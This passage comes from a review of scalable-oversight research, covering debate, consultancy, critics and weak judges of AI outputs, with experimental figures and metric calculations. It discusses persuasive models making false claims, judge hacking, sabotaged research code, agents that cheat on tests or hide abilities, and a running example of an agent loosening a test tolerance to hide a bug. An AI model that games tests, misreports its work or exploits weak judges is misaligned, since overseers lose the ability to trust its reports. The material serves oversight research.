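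Over 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The small net change with consultancy combined large shifts in both directions. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, but those who started out right abandoned the right answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the falsehood.

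Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about equally often under either method. Debate did better mainly because fewer judges abandoned a right answer. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, but debate's 4.7-point lead among them could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a description of each participant's background and beliefs and had it judge the claims as that person. These judges reached 78.5% with debate, well above the people they imitated. They may have done better simply because GPT-4o had more information about COVID-19.

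A judge may also have an opinion about the model, since a developer who asks people to check a capable model's work will often have to tell them that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. It was right on three-quarters of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The basic set-up was open consultancy, because the model chose which answer to give.

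In the researchers' first study, 192 people discussed questions with the model. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. This group's final accuracy was 73% and the other group's was 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Always accepting the model's own answer would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

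In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They scored an average of 73% with the list and 74% without it, again slightly lower than if they had accepted every answer. Ten people with no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 who had help.

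The research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues think participants became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. In the tolerance case, a judge who has heard that the agent is usually right might confirm that the program works in low precision and that badly chosen tolerances are common. Both facts would make the edit look better, even though they have nothing to do with line 41.

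Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with debate, or any similar method, than with a modern frontier model that chose its own side.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used much stronger debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the 507 participants judged a single case about one of ten scientific or technological developments that few people know well. About half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements. Some then read a debate with three short turns per side and chose again, while others questioned a consultant to which the researchers had assigned one of the statements.

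Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would have produced about 46 correct answers, so roughly half of the improvement only brought the judges up to chance. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group. The result still favours debate, but less strongly than a 16-point rise suggests.

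These judges ended up far less accurate than those in the story experiments. One likely reason is that the debaters argued from what the model already knew and had no trusted text to quote, so the judges had nothing to check their claims against. Khan and colleagues' judges had also been trained and selected, whereas these were ordinary online participants who saw one debate each.

Groups of judges did better than individuals when Carro and colleagues combined their separate verdicts by weighted voting, in which a confident vote counts for more. The groups' answers were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, compared with 62.5% for a plain majority vote. Voting helped here because most people leaned towards the correct answer after the debate. People who discussed the debate in small groups were no more accurate after the discussion (62.2%) than before it (63.0%).

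The same debates gave mixed results when language models judged them. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85.3% of the time before the debate and 78.9% after it, though the drop could be due to chance. It did no better with a consultant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate. The small ones may have been unable to follow it.

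Carro and colleagues also gave model judges true or false beliefs through their prompts and put them on panels. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% on panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Copies tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. On panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### A persuasive adviser with no opponent

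In 2023, judges could often tell when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer, but it isn't safe to assume they still can with newer models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or a model tried to change someone's view on a political issue. On a scale of 0 to 100, models moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on research and competed for cash prizes.

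The models seem to have won by writing more, averaging 294 words a reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that it had lied or made things up.

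Each of these people heard one side, as a judge does in consultancy. Political opinions have no answer key, so Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure how often the models led people into error. Still, if people can't tell true claims from false ones in conversation, a judge with only one adviser is very vulnerable when that adviser has an unintended goal. Most of the effect wore off within ten months, but that does little to help a developer, who uses the judge's label straight away.

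A second debater could point out the false claims if it had enough room. A model without a length limit made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than a critic could answer in a few short turns. The experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. limited how much each side could write, which may have protected their judges more than people realised at the time.

### What a hidden story can stand in for

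In the story experiments, the judge lacks the text but would understand it if given it, so a good quotation supplies what the judge is missing. In the tolerance case, the judge already has the whole program but may not know enough to see what is wrong with it. A critic who quotes line 41 in full still has to explain why rounding there matters. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts differed from their judges only in what they could read, and that future models may also be better at reasoning.

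Fixing the two answers in advance also makes the debaters' work easier, because the experimenter has already found the right answer and assigned someone to defend it. In a contested case, a critic has to find the problem on line 41 by itself.

To score the verdicts, researchers also need questions with known answers, and they tend to discard arguable ones. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with enough time had agreed. Michael and colleagues filtered theirs in a similar way, but their debaters still thought about a tenth were arguable. Questions about acceptability will often be arguable too, because people can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it hid a problem or fixed one.

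The debaters in these studies argued for falsehoods because researchers prompted them to. Developers had trained the models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work on a model that deceives people for reasons of its own.

These percentages are averages over questions that the researchers chose, but acceptability is a standard for every input. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters defended fixed statements, so nobody was searching for the false claims that judges would find easiest to believe. Training would reward a model for finding such claims. Even a judge who is right 94% of the time gets about one case in seventeen wrong, which leaves room for judge hacking.

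## Experiments with model judges, and what debate is compared with

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the experiments with people covered only a few kinds of question. A language model can judge thousands of debates, and one weaker than the debaters can stand in for a person supervising a more capable system. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used model judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and made about five million calls to models.

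### Nine tasks and four judges

The debaters and the consultant were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. All of them are far less capable than the models of 2026. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, and each debate lasted three rounds. In assigned consultancy, the consultant argued for the right answer in one session and for the wrong answer in another.

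Three of the tasks hid an article from the judge, much as Michael et al. and Khan et al. had hidden a story. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One of these six used school mathematics problems, and the judge had to choose which of two short programs computed the right result. This task is the most like the tolerance case, because the judge has all the code and has to work out what is wrong with it.

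Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with Gemma 7B. But every judge, even a weak one, did better when it could read the article than when it relied on two debaters quoting from it.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was hardly better than no help. On the text-only tasks, debate made GPT-3.5 somewhat more accurate, while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate with a debate than without one. Kenton and colleagues give these last two results little weight, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. But the other two judges, which best represent a weak supervisor, still benefited little or not at all. Debate did better than consultancy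 on these tasks mostly because consultancy made the judges less accurate.

Carro and colleagues saw something similar with Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with an assigned consultant, a slightly larger drop than with debate. They also prompted judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate slightly reinforced both kinds of belief, raising accuracy from 91% to 93% among judges given true beliefs and lowering it from 13% to 8% among those given false ones. A consultant had the opposite effect, lowering the first group's accuracy from 92% to 75% and raising the second's from 11% to 21%.

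### When the judge can't follow the argument

To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Half came from a logic task in which the judge must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of those 12 debates, the judge made its own logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use it. Unlike a judge that only lacks access to a text, a judge that lacks skill may reject a correct objection.

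The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited its answer. The same could easily happen in disputes about acceptability. For example, if a developer's rule is that an agent must not hide a problem, the proposer can argue about what counts as hiding.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debates of one round and three. In a single round where both sides speak at the same time, neither can answer the other, so the debate amounts to double consultancy. The rebuttals in later rounds therefore had no detectable benefit in this experiment. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy, perhaps because it relied on its own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters' arguments.

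More persuasive debaters made judges slightly more accurate when the article was hidden, but made little difference on the other text-only tasks. Khan and colleagues' stronger result with stories may not carry over to problems that take skill. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on the 2024 study and used a set of questions about common misconceptions. Judges with greater general ability did better, but the debaters' ability made no difference.

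Training could change this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned the judge models mainly to answer questions directly, which would make judging a debate unfamiliar to them. The study also used debaters that were only prompted to argue, and debaters trained to win might make better use of the extra rounds.

### What happens when the consultant picks its side

Consultants in these experiments were assigned the wrong answer half the time, and few people would consult an adviser that unreliable. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses the answer it argues for. They approximated this by using only the existing sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. That answer was right 88% of the time on the hidden-article tasks, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on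 questions with images. For open debate, they treated the copy defending the model's own answer as the one that had chosen its side.

With this change, consultancy no longer looked worse overall. When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the remaining tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

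The judges agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were accurate only because it was usually right. In open debate they sided with the model's answer less often, which made them slightly less accurate when that answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

A short calculation shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose a judge sides with the consultant a share d of the time, whatever the consultant argues, and the consultant is right a share p of the time. The judge gets a case right by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one:

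accuracy = pd + (1 − p)(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the judge is right 50% of the time if p = 0.5 and 82% of the time if p = 0.9, though it has no ability to spot a falsehood in either case. At p = 0.5 it is right 50% of the time for every value of d, so assigned consultancy gives a judge no credit for trusting an adviser that is usually reliable. At p = 0.9 the judge would do better by accepting everything, which would make it right 90% of the time.

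Now suppose that a developer has 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are acceptable, and the consultant defends all of them. The same judge accepts 810 of the acceptable outputs and 90 of the 100 unacceptable ones, so it is right 82% of the time. A judge who hears debates might accept 720 of the acceptable outputs and 30 of the unacceptable ones. That judge is right 79% of the time, but accepts a third as many unacceptable outputs. If the verdicts are used as training labels, where wrong acceptances do the most harm, the second judge is better.

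With these figures, consultancy has the higher overall accuracy only if more than about 86% of the outputs are acceptable. A capable coding agent might well exceed that share on its ordinary work. The share is probably lower among contested cases, because a first review has already removed the outputs that were easy to accept.

Suppose that 950 of an agent's 1,000 edits are acceptable, and the first review leaves the judge unsure about 100 edits, including 40 of the 50 unacceptable ones. The share of acceptable edits, p, is then 0.6 among those 100, compared with 0.95 among all 1,000. On those 100 edits, the consultancy judge would be right 58% of the time and the debate judge 76%.

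An unintended goal could lower p further. If an agent's goal is to make its tests pass, a copy acting as consultant may defend every loosened tolerance, and the relevant p is the share of those edits that are acceptable. That share could be small even if the agent can tell which edits hide a bug. A developer can't measure it without the labels that the judge is supposed to provide. It is safer to compare methods by the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge accepts, and to report separately the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects.

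Setting p to 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because an experimenter who assigns wrong answers at random will often ask the consultant to defend one that is easy to see through. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the model would have chosen itself, probably because those questions were harder. Assigned consultancy may therefore overstate how often an adviser misleads the judge and understate how hard each case is.

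Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. Elasky and colleagues, who let the model choose its answer, found an advantage for debate in three of five pairings of models. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a commenter accepts that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways but argues that research on supervising stronger systems needs to test the adversarial setting. Open consultancy with today's mostly truthful models fits everyday use, but it provides little evidence about a model that has a reason to mislead.

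### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would beat most methods that use a weak judge, even though it has no supervision.

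They object to assigned consultancy for a related reason. If debate beats it, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side half the time. A judge answering alone is also an unfair baseline if debaters can show the judge parts of a hidden text, because the judge alone then has less information than in a debate.

Their alternative compares what a model would earn by arguing for the truth with what it would earn by arguing for a falsehood. They call the result the agent score difference:

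agent score difference = log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the model defends it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the model defends it)

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge who believes the model with probability 0.9 whatever it argues, and it is also zero for OpenTrust. The measure doesn't depend on p, so nobody has to guess how often a future model would choose to lie.

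Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared debate with other methods on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the debaters had a calculator. Debate gave the largest advantage to the truth. Consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the model and reward it only for agreeing with the judge's own opinion. It also did worse than a single argument with no questions from the judge, which the researchers call propaganda. They suggest that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, because each question gave the consultant another chance to persuade it.

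This is stronger evidence for debate than a finding that judges are more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, but it comes from one weak judge and easy questions. It also depends on models that lie when researchers tell them to, and a model with its own reason to deceive might lie differently.

The measure is better suited to training than to judging single outputs. Suppose a judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.2 and the lying model with probability 0.1. The difference in log probability is 0.69, higher than in the first example, because honesty doubles the model's chance of being believed. But a developer who used that judge's verdicts as labels would reject nearly everything, including most of the good work.

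### Loose arguments and a few fact-checks

Most of these experiments let the debaters argue in ordinary prose, which may give a dishonest debater too much freedom. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of this format. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had already seen some of them in early trials, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). Dishonest debaters often avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, so Barnes and Christiano turned to more structured formats.

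Another remedy is to let the judge check some of the facts. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), in which debaters describe an image to a judge who can't see it, warns that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't there. A fact-checker might catch these false descriptions, but a small experiment suggests that making a few checks can be worse than making none.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 invent three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description of a world and debated each question three times. One defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge had not read the description but could ask a separate model whether the description supported a claim.

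When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates if the judge had no checks, 8.8% with one check and 9.4% with two. It won 5.3% with five checks and none with twenty, though the twenty-check test covered only 39 debates. With a smaller judge of 8 billion parameters, the dishonest debater won 18.6% of debates with no checks and 26.1% with two.

The two judges mostly made different kinds of mistakes. The larger one often checked a true claim by the honest debater and got a misleading "no". For example, it checked whether the description said a penalty had been paid without dispute. The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the checker returned "no", and the judge counted this against the honest debater. The smaller judge's mistakes usually came from confirming a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then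 accepting the rest of that debater's argument.

A better checker could prevent many errors of the first kind. The second kind resembles the false confidence that Recchia and colleagues saw in people. Debate can help here if the critic identifies a check that would settle the question, but the judge still has to choose that check over the one the proposer argues for.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

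Debate requires each side to keep defending its answer, even if the other side has given it good reason to change its mind. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop this rule. In their method, two models look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on. After each exchange, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the verdict.

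They tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many of them at graduate level. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers kept only questions on which the two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Averaged over the tests, the judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
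| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

This is a bad result for debate. One of the two models always had the right answer, so a judge choosing between them at random would have been right half the time. Judges were less accurate when the models rebutted each other than when they were shown two separate cases. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve comparisons, although its average lead was 21.3 points with one pair of models and only 4.3 with the other.

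People who favour adversarial debate can reply that the judge contributed almost nothing to the winning method. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The result therefore measures how well two models can settle a question between themselves. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure. This strategy resembles OpenTrust, although a developer may not know in advance which model is better.

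Agreement was also weak evidence that the answer was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on the wrong answer in roughly four cases out of ten, even though one of them had started with the right one. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its decisions, and in more than a third of all its decisions it changed from a right answer to a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap, and acknowledge that it could lead people to rely too much on the models.

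They assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and say that either method would be vulnerable if a model were fundamentally dishonest. A defender of debate would argue that disagreement resolution is more vulnerable, because the opponent can adopt the proposer's answer and leave the judge with no objection to hear, whereas a debate opponent is rewarded for exposing a dishonest proposer. If the agent and its critic agreed that the new tolerance was fine, the judge would probably accept it without learning about line 41.

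The choice of models also matters. Jiang and colleagues paired different models and discarded every question on which the models agreed. Two copies of one model would probably agree more often from the start, including on mistakes they share, and a method for resolving disagreements cannot correct those mistakes.

Debate also did better with more capable judges. Jiang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, ranking the judges by how well they answered without help. Disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. This supports using debate when the judge can follow the argument and has reason to doubt the models' honesty. If the judge is too weak to tell which side is right, an opponent's incentive to expose a lie offers little protection, because the judge may not believe the opponent.

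## Experiments in which the judge accepts or rejects one output

In most experiments so far, the judge chose between two answers and knew that one was right. The judge of the edit that loosens the tolerance has only that edit and must accept or reject it. Most such edits will be fine, so a judge that accepts everything will usually be right, but a wrong acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection.

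A judge of single outputs can become better at telling good work from bad, or just more likely to reject. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the two separately. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, and they always had the evidence needed to catch every error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how carefully the recommending model had checked its work. When the evidence did not name the restaurant it described, adding this account lowered the judges' accuracy from 80% to 70%. The judges were no worse at spotting errors, but they became more likely to reject, and wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%.

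Whether that is a bad trade depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are, and on how common errors are. Half of the recommendations in Chen and colleagues' study were wrong. In 1,000 such cases, the detailed account prevented 7 missed errors and caused 105 extra false alarms, so it was worth having only if a missed error was at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one recommendation in a hundred had been wrong, with the same error rates, a missed error would have had to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

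### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on verdicts of this kind. A proposer wrote a solution to a problem, and a critic, which was a copy of the same model, said whether the solution was correct and why. The two then exchanged two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, accepted or rejected the solution. Open consultancy left out the critic. In two shorter versions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

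The problems included 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests could score, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and produce the next grid exactly. In June 2026 the team added more than 700 hard mathematics problems to *When does debate help a weak judge*, its online account of the work.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, the F1 score is

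F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly rejected)

A matching score covers correct solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepts everything catches no wrong solutions, so its macro-F1 is low even if most solutions are right. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
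| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
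| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. The last is a weak success, because the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it read only the solution, so debate led because consultancy made the judge do worse. Compared with a judge that read only the solution, debate helped noticeably in four rows.

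Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. On code, about 26 of every 100 solutions by the larger Qwen model were wrong. The judge accepted 16 of those 26 with consultancy but only 9, about a third, with debate. Under either method, it rejected only three or four of the 74 correct solutions.

The results for the Opus judge were more mixed. When it saw only the solution, it was too strict, rejecting 21 correct solutions and accepting 16 wrong ones per 100 puzzles. Debate cut the wrong rejections to about one but slightly increased the wrong acceptances, to 18 or 19. The judge's macro-F1 rose by 15 points, but a developer who cared mainly about wrong acceptances would have done slightly better without the critic.

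### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues compared the five pairings on code and logic to find what distinguished those that gained from those that did not. They found that, for a pairing to gain, the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

The first condition requires more than a debater that is better at checking solutions than at producing them, though that is often given as the reason to expect debate to work. Every debater model met that description, but the gpt-oss and small Qwen judges could already classify code about as well as their critics, so they had little to gain from them.

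In one programming task, the program had to decide whether the sizes of all the subtrees in a tree with a given number of nodes could add up to a given total. For three nodes the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's code refused only totals below 3. A judge without a critic traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the code. After a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a three-node example that neither debater had run, found the error and rejected the code.

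In another task, the program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table in which the code handled zero as a special case, although no line of the code did so. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning to see how common each pattern was. Among correct verdicts, the judges that gained from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, perhaps because it relied on the critic to do the checking. Nobody compared these reviews with human ones, but reviewer error alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

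The team later suggested that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's better classification and that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may be because the problems were harder. But in every pairing that gained from debate, the judge's macro-F1 also ended up within three points of the critic's.

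The critic's misses therefore matter a great deal. It endorsed about a quarter of the larger Qwen model's wrong programs and half of the wrong Opus puzzle solutions, although it had no incentive to cover for the proposer. Critics also invented faults. They rarely did so on the puzzles, where several worked examples limit what a critic can plausibly allege, but the small Qwen critic objected to about one in six correct programs. In a typical false objection, the critic traced the code but left out a step. The judges in these experiments could not run the code to check.

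### How much one critique can do

In the three code and logic pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether or not they read the speeches after the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. With the larger Qwen models, a single critique cost about 2 cents per programming task, compared with 6 cents for a full debate.

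The benefit doesn't seem to come from giving the judge more text, since an independent check helped more than a second advocate did. When Elasky and colleagues gave judges two independent consultants, each defending its own program, the larger Qwen judge improved by a statistically insignificant 2 points and the smaller one got 6 points worse.

A stronger judge benefits less from the critique. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a copy of the 122-billion-parameter debater, debate's lead over consultancy on code shrank from 14 points to 3, because consultancy scores rose while debate scores barely moved. Simplifying the weaker judge's prompt also reduced the lead, to 7 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code itself, and the judge sometimes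 reported nonexistent bugs that neither debater had alleged.

They therefore recommend an audit before anyone relies on a critic. The audit uses a small set of labelled outputs to test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible advice for code with tests, but in contested cases the developer lacks trustworthy labels.

The experiment measures verdicts, so it leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

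### A critic that is free to agree

In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge*, the commenter who wanted adversarial tests objected that this arrangement is more like "a scaffolded grader" than debate, because the critic may side with the proposer. The commenter also suspected that debate might score higher without helping the judge tell right from wrong, because macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, and a consultant tends to make judges say yes.

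Elasky and colleagues concede the first point. They chose a free critic to allow a fair comparison with a consultant who picks its own answer, and they hope to train models in both this game and a zero-sum one. In their planned version, the two debaters compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, they get nothing if the answer is right and are both penalised if it is wrong.

That penalty would discourage lazy agreement, provided someone knows the answer is wrong, as hidden tests make possible on a programming task. In a contested case, the judge's verdict is the only one available, and a judge that follows its critic would rarely reject a solution both debaters endorse. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest in the cases for which debate was proposed. The results are good evidence that an honest, capable critic helps a weak judge, but they provide little evidence about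 a critic with a reason to withhold objections.

The reply about scoring is stronger. The team calculated how judges would score if they accepted solutions at random, at the same rates as the real judges. On code with the larger Qwen models, the random debate judge would lead by only about 1 point, while the real one led by 14. The team also tried Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions accepted plus the share of wrong solutions rejected, minus one. It is zero for any judge that guesses, however often that judge accepts. All five gains also appeared on this measure. In plain accuracy, they ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

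### Safety rules and sabotage

Other experiments have had a critic and a defender debate whether a model's reply breaks a safety rule. Lin, Shen and colleagues (*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, 2025) collected 11,100 replies to prompts that tried to get models to misbehave, and had people label them. They measured each judge's agreement with these labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A small Qwen model judging debates scored 0.73, compared with 0.55 for an earlier multi-agent method using the same model. GPT-4o scored 0.76 without debate, at about twice the cost. As in the experiments with code, debate brought a small judge nearly to the level of a large one.

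Debate did less well in *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025), which tested it on replies to people in emotionally sensitive situations. It caught more of the harmful replies but flagged too many borderline ones. Having a second model correct the first one's rating, or taking a majority of several ratings, gave a better trade-off between missing harmful replies and flagging too many borderline ones.

The least encouraging result comes from *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026), an early report on continuing work. Debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting research code that someone had subtly sabotaged. Splitting the inspection among many agents, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage, did better, though the difference could be due to chance.

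### What happens when bad outputs are rare

Even an accurate judge's rejections are mostly false alarms if nearly every output it sees is acceptable. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are unacceptable, and that one judge is right 84% of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable outputs, while another is right 74% of the time on both. These figures are borrowed from a different task, the hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues, where they were the accuracies of human judges with debate and with consultancy, respectively.

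| Use of the judge | Unacceptable outputs caught | Acceptable outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 74% judge, all 10,000 outputs | 74 | 2,574 |
| 84% judge, all 10,000 outputs | 84 | 1,584 |
| 84% judge, 400 contested cases | 84 | 48 |

The better judge raises nearly a thousand fewer false alarms, but about 95% of the outputs it flags are still acceptable. The bottom row shows the results if a first review narrows the 10,000 outputs to 400 contested cases that include all 100 unacceptable ones. Nearly two-thirds of the flags are then correct, and the judge reads 400 debates instead of 10,000.

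Choosing which outputs to debate affects the result more here than the ten-point difference between the judges. It also carries most of the risk, because debate can't catch unacceptable outputs that the first review passes. If that review passes 20 of the 100 unacceptable outputs, the judge with 84% accuracy catches about 67 of the remaining 80. Contested cases are also harder than average by definition, so the judge's accuracy on them may be lower than 84%.

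Real judges rarely make both errors at the same rate. If the larger Qwen judge kept its error rates from the programming tasks, it would catch about 39 of the 100 unacceptable outputs with consultancy and 67 with debate. In either case, it would also wrongly reject around 460 or 470 acceptable outputs.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found the same trade-off when they had models read logs of other agents' work. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tests and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. At that rate, they would also wrongly flag 495 of 9,900 logs that contain no misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but aren't yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

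### Disagreement about the standard

All these calculations assume that each output really is acceptable or unacceptable. In the tolerance case, the debaters disagree about a fact, and the judge can settle it with a test. But suppose the agent had written, "Fixed by widening the tolerance to allow for the rounding on line 41." Everybody would then know what caused the error and what the agent changed, but reviewers could still disagree in a way that no test can settle. One might say that the agent hid a bug and called it fixed, and another that it hid nothing because it explained the change.

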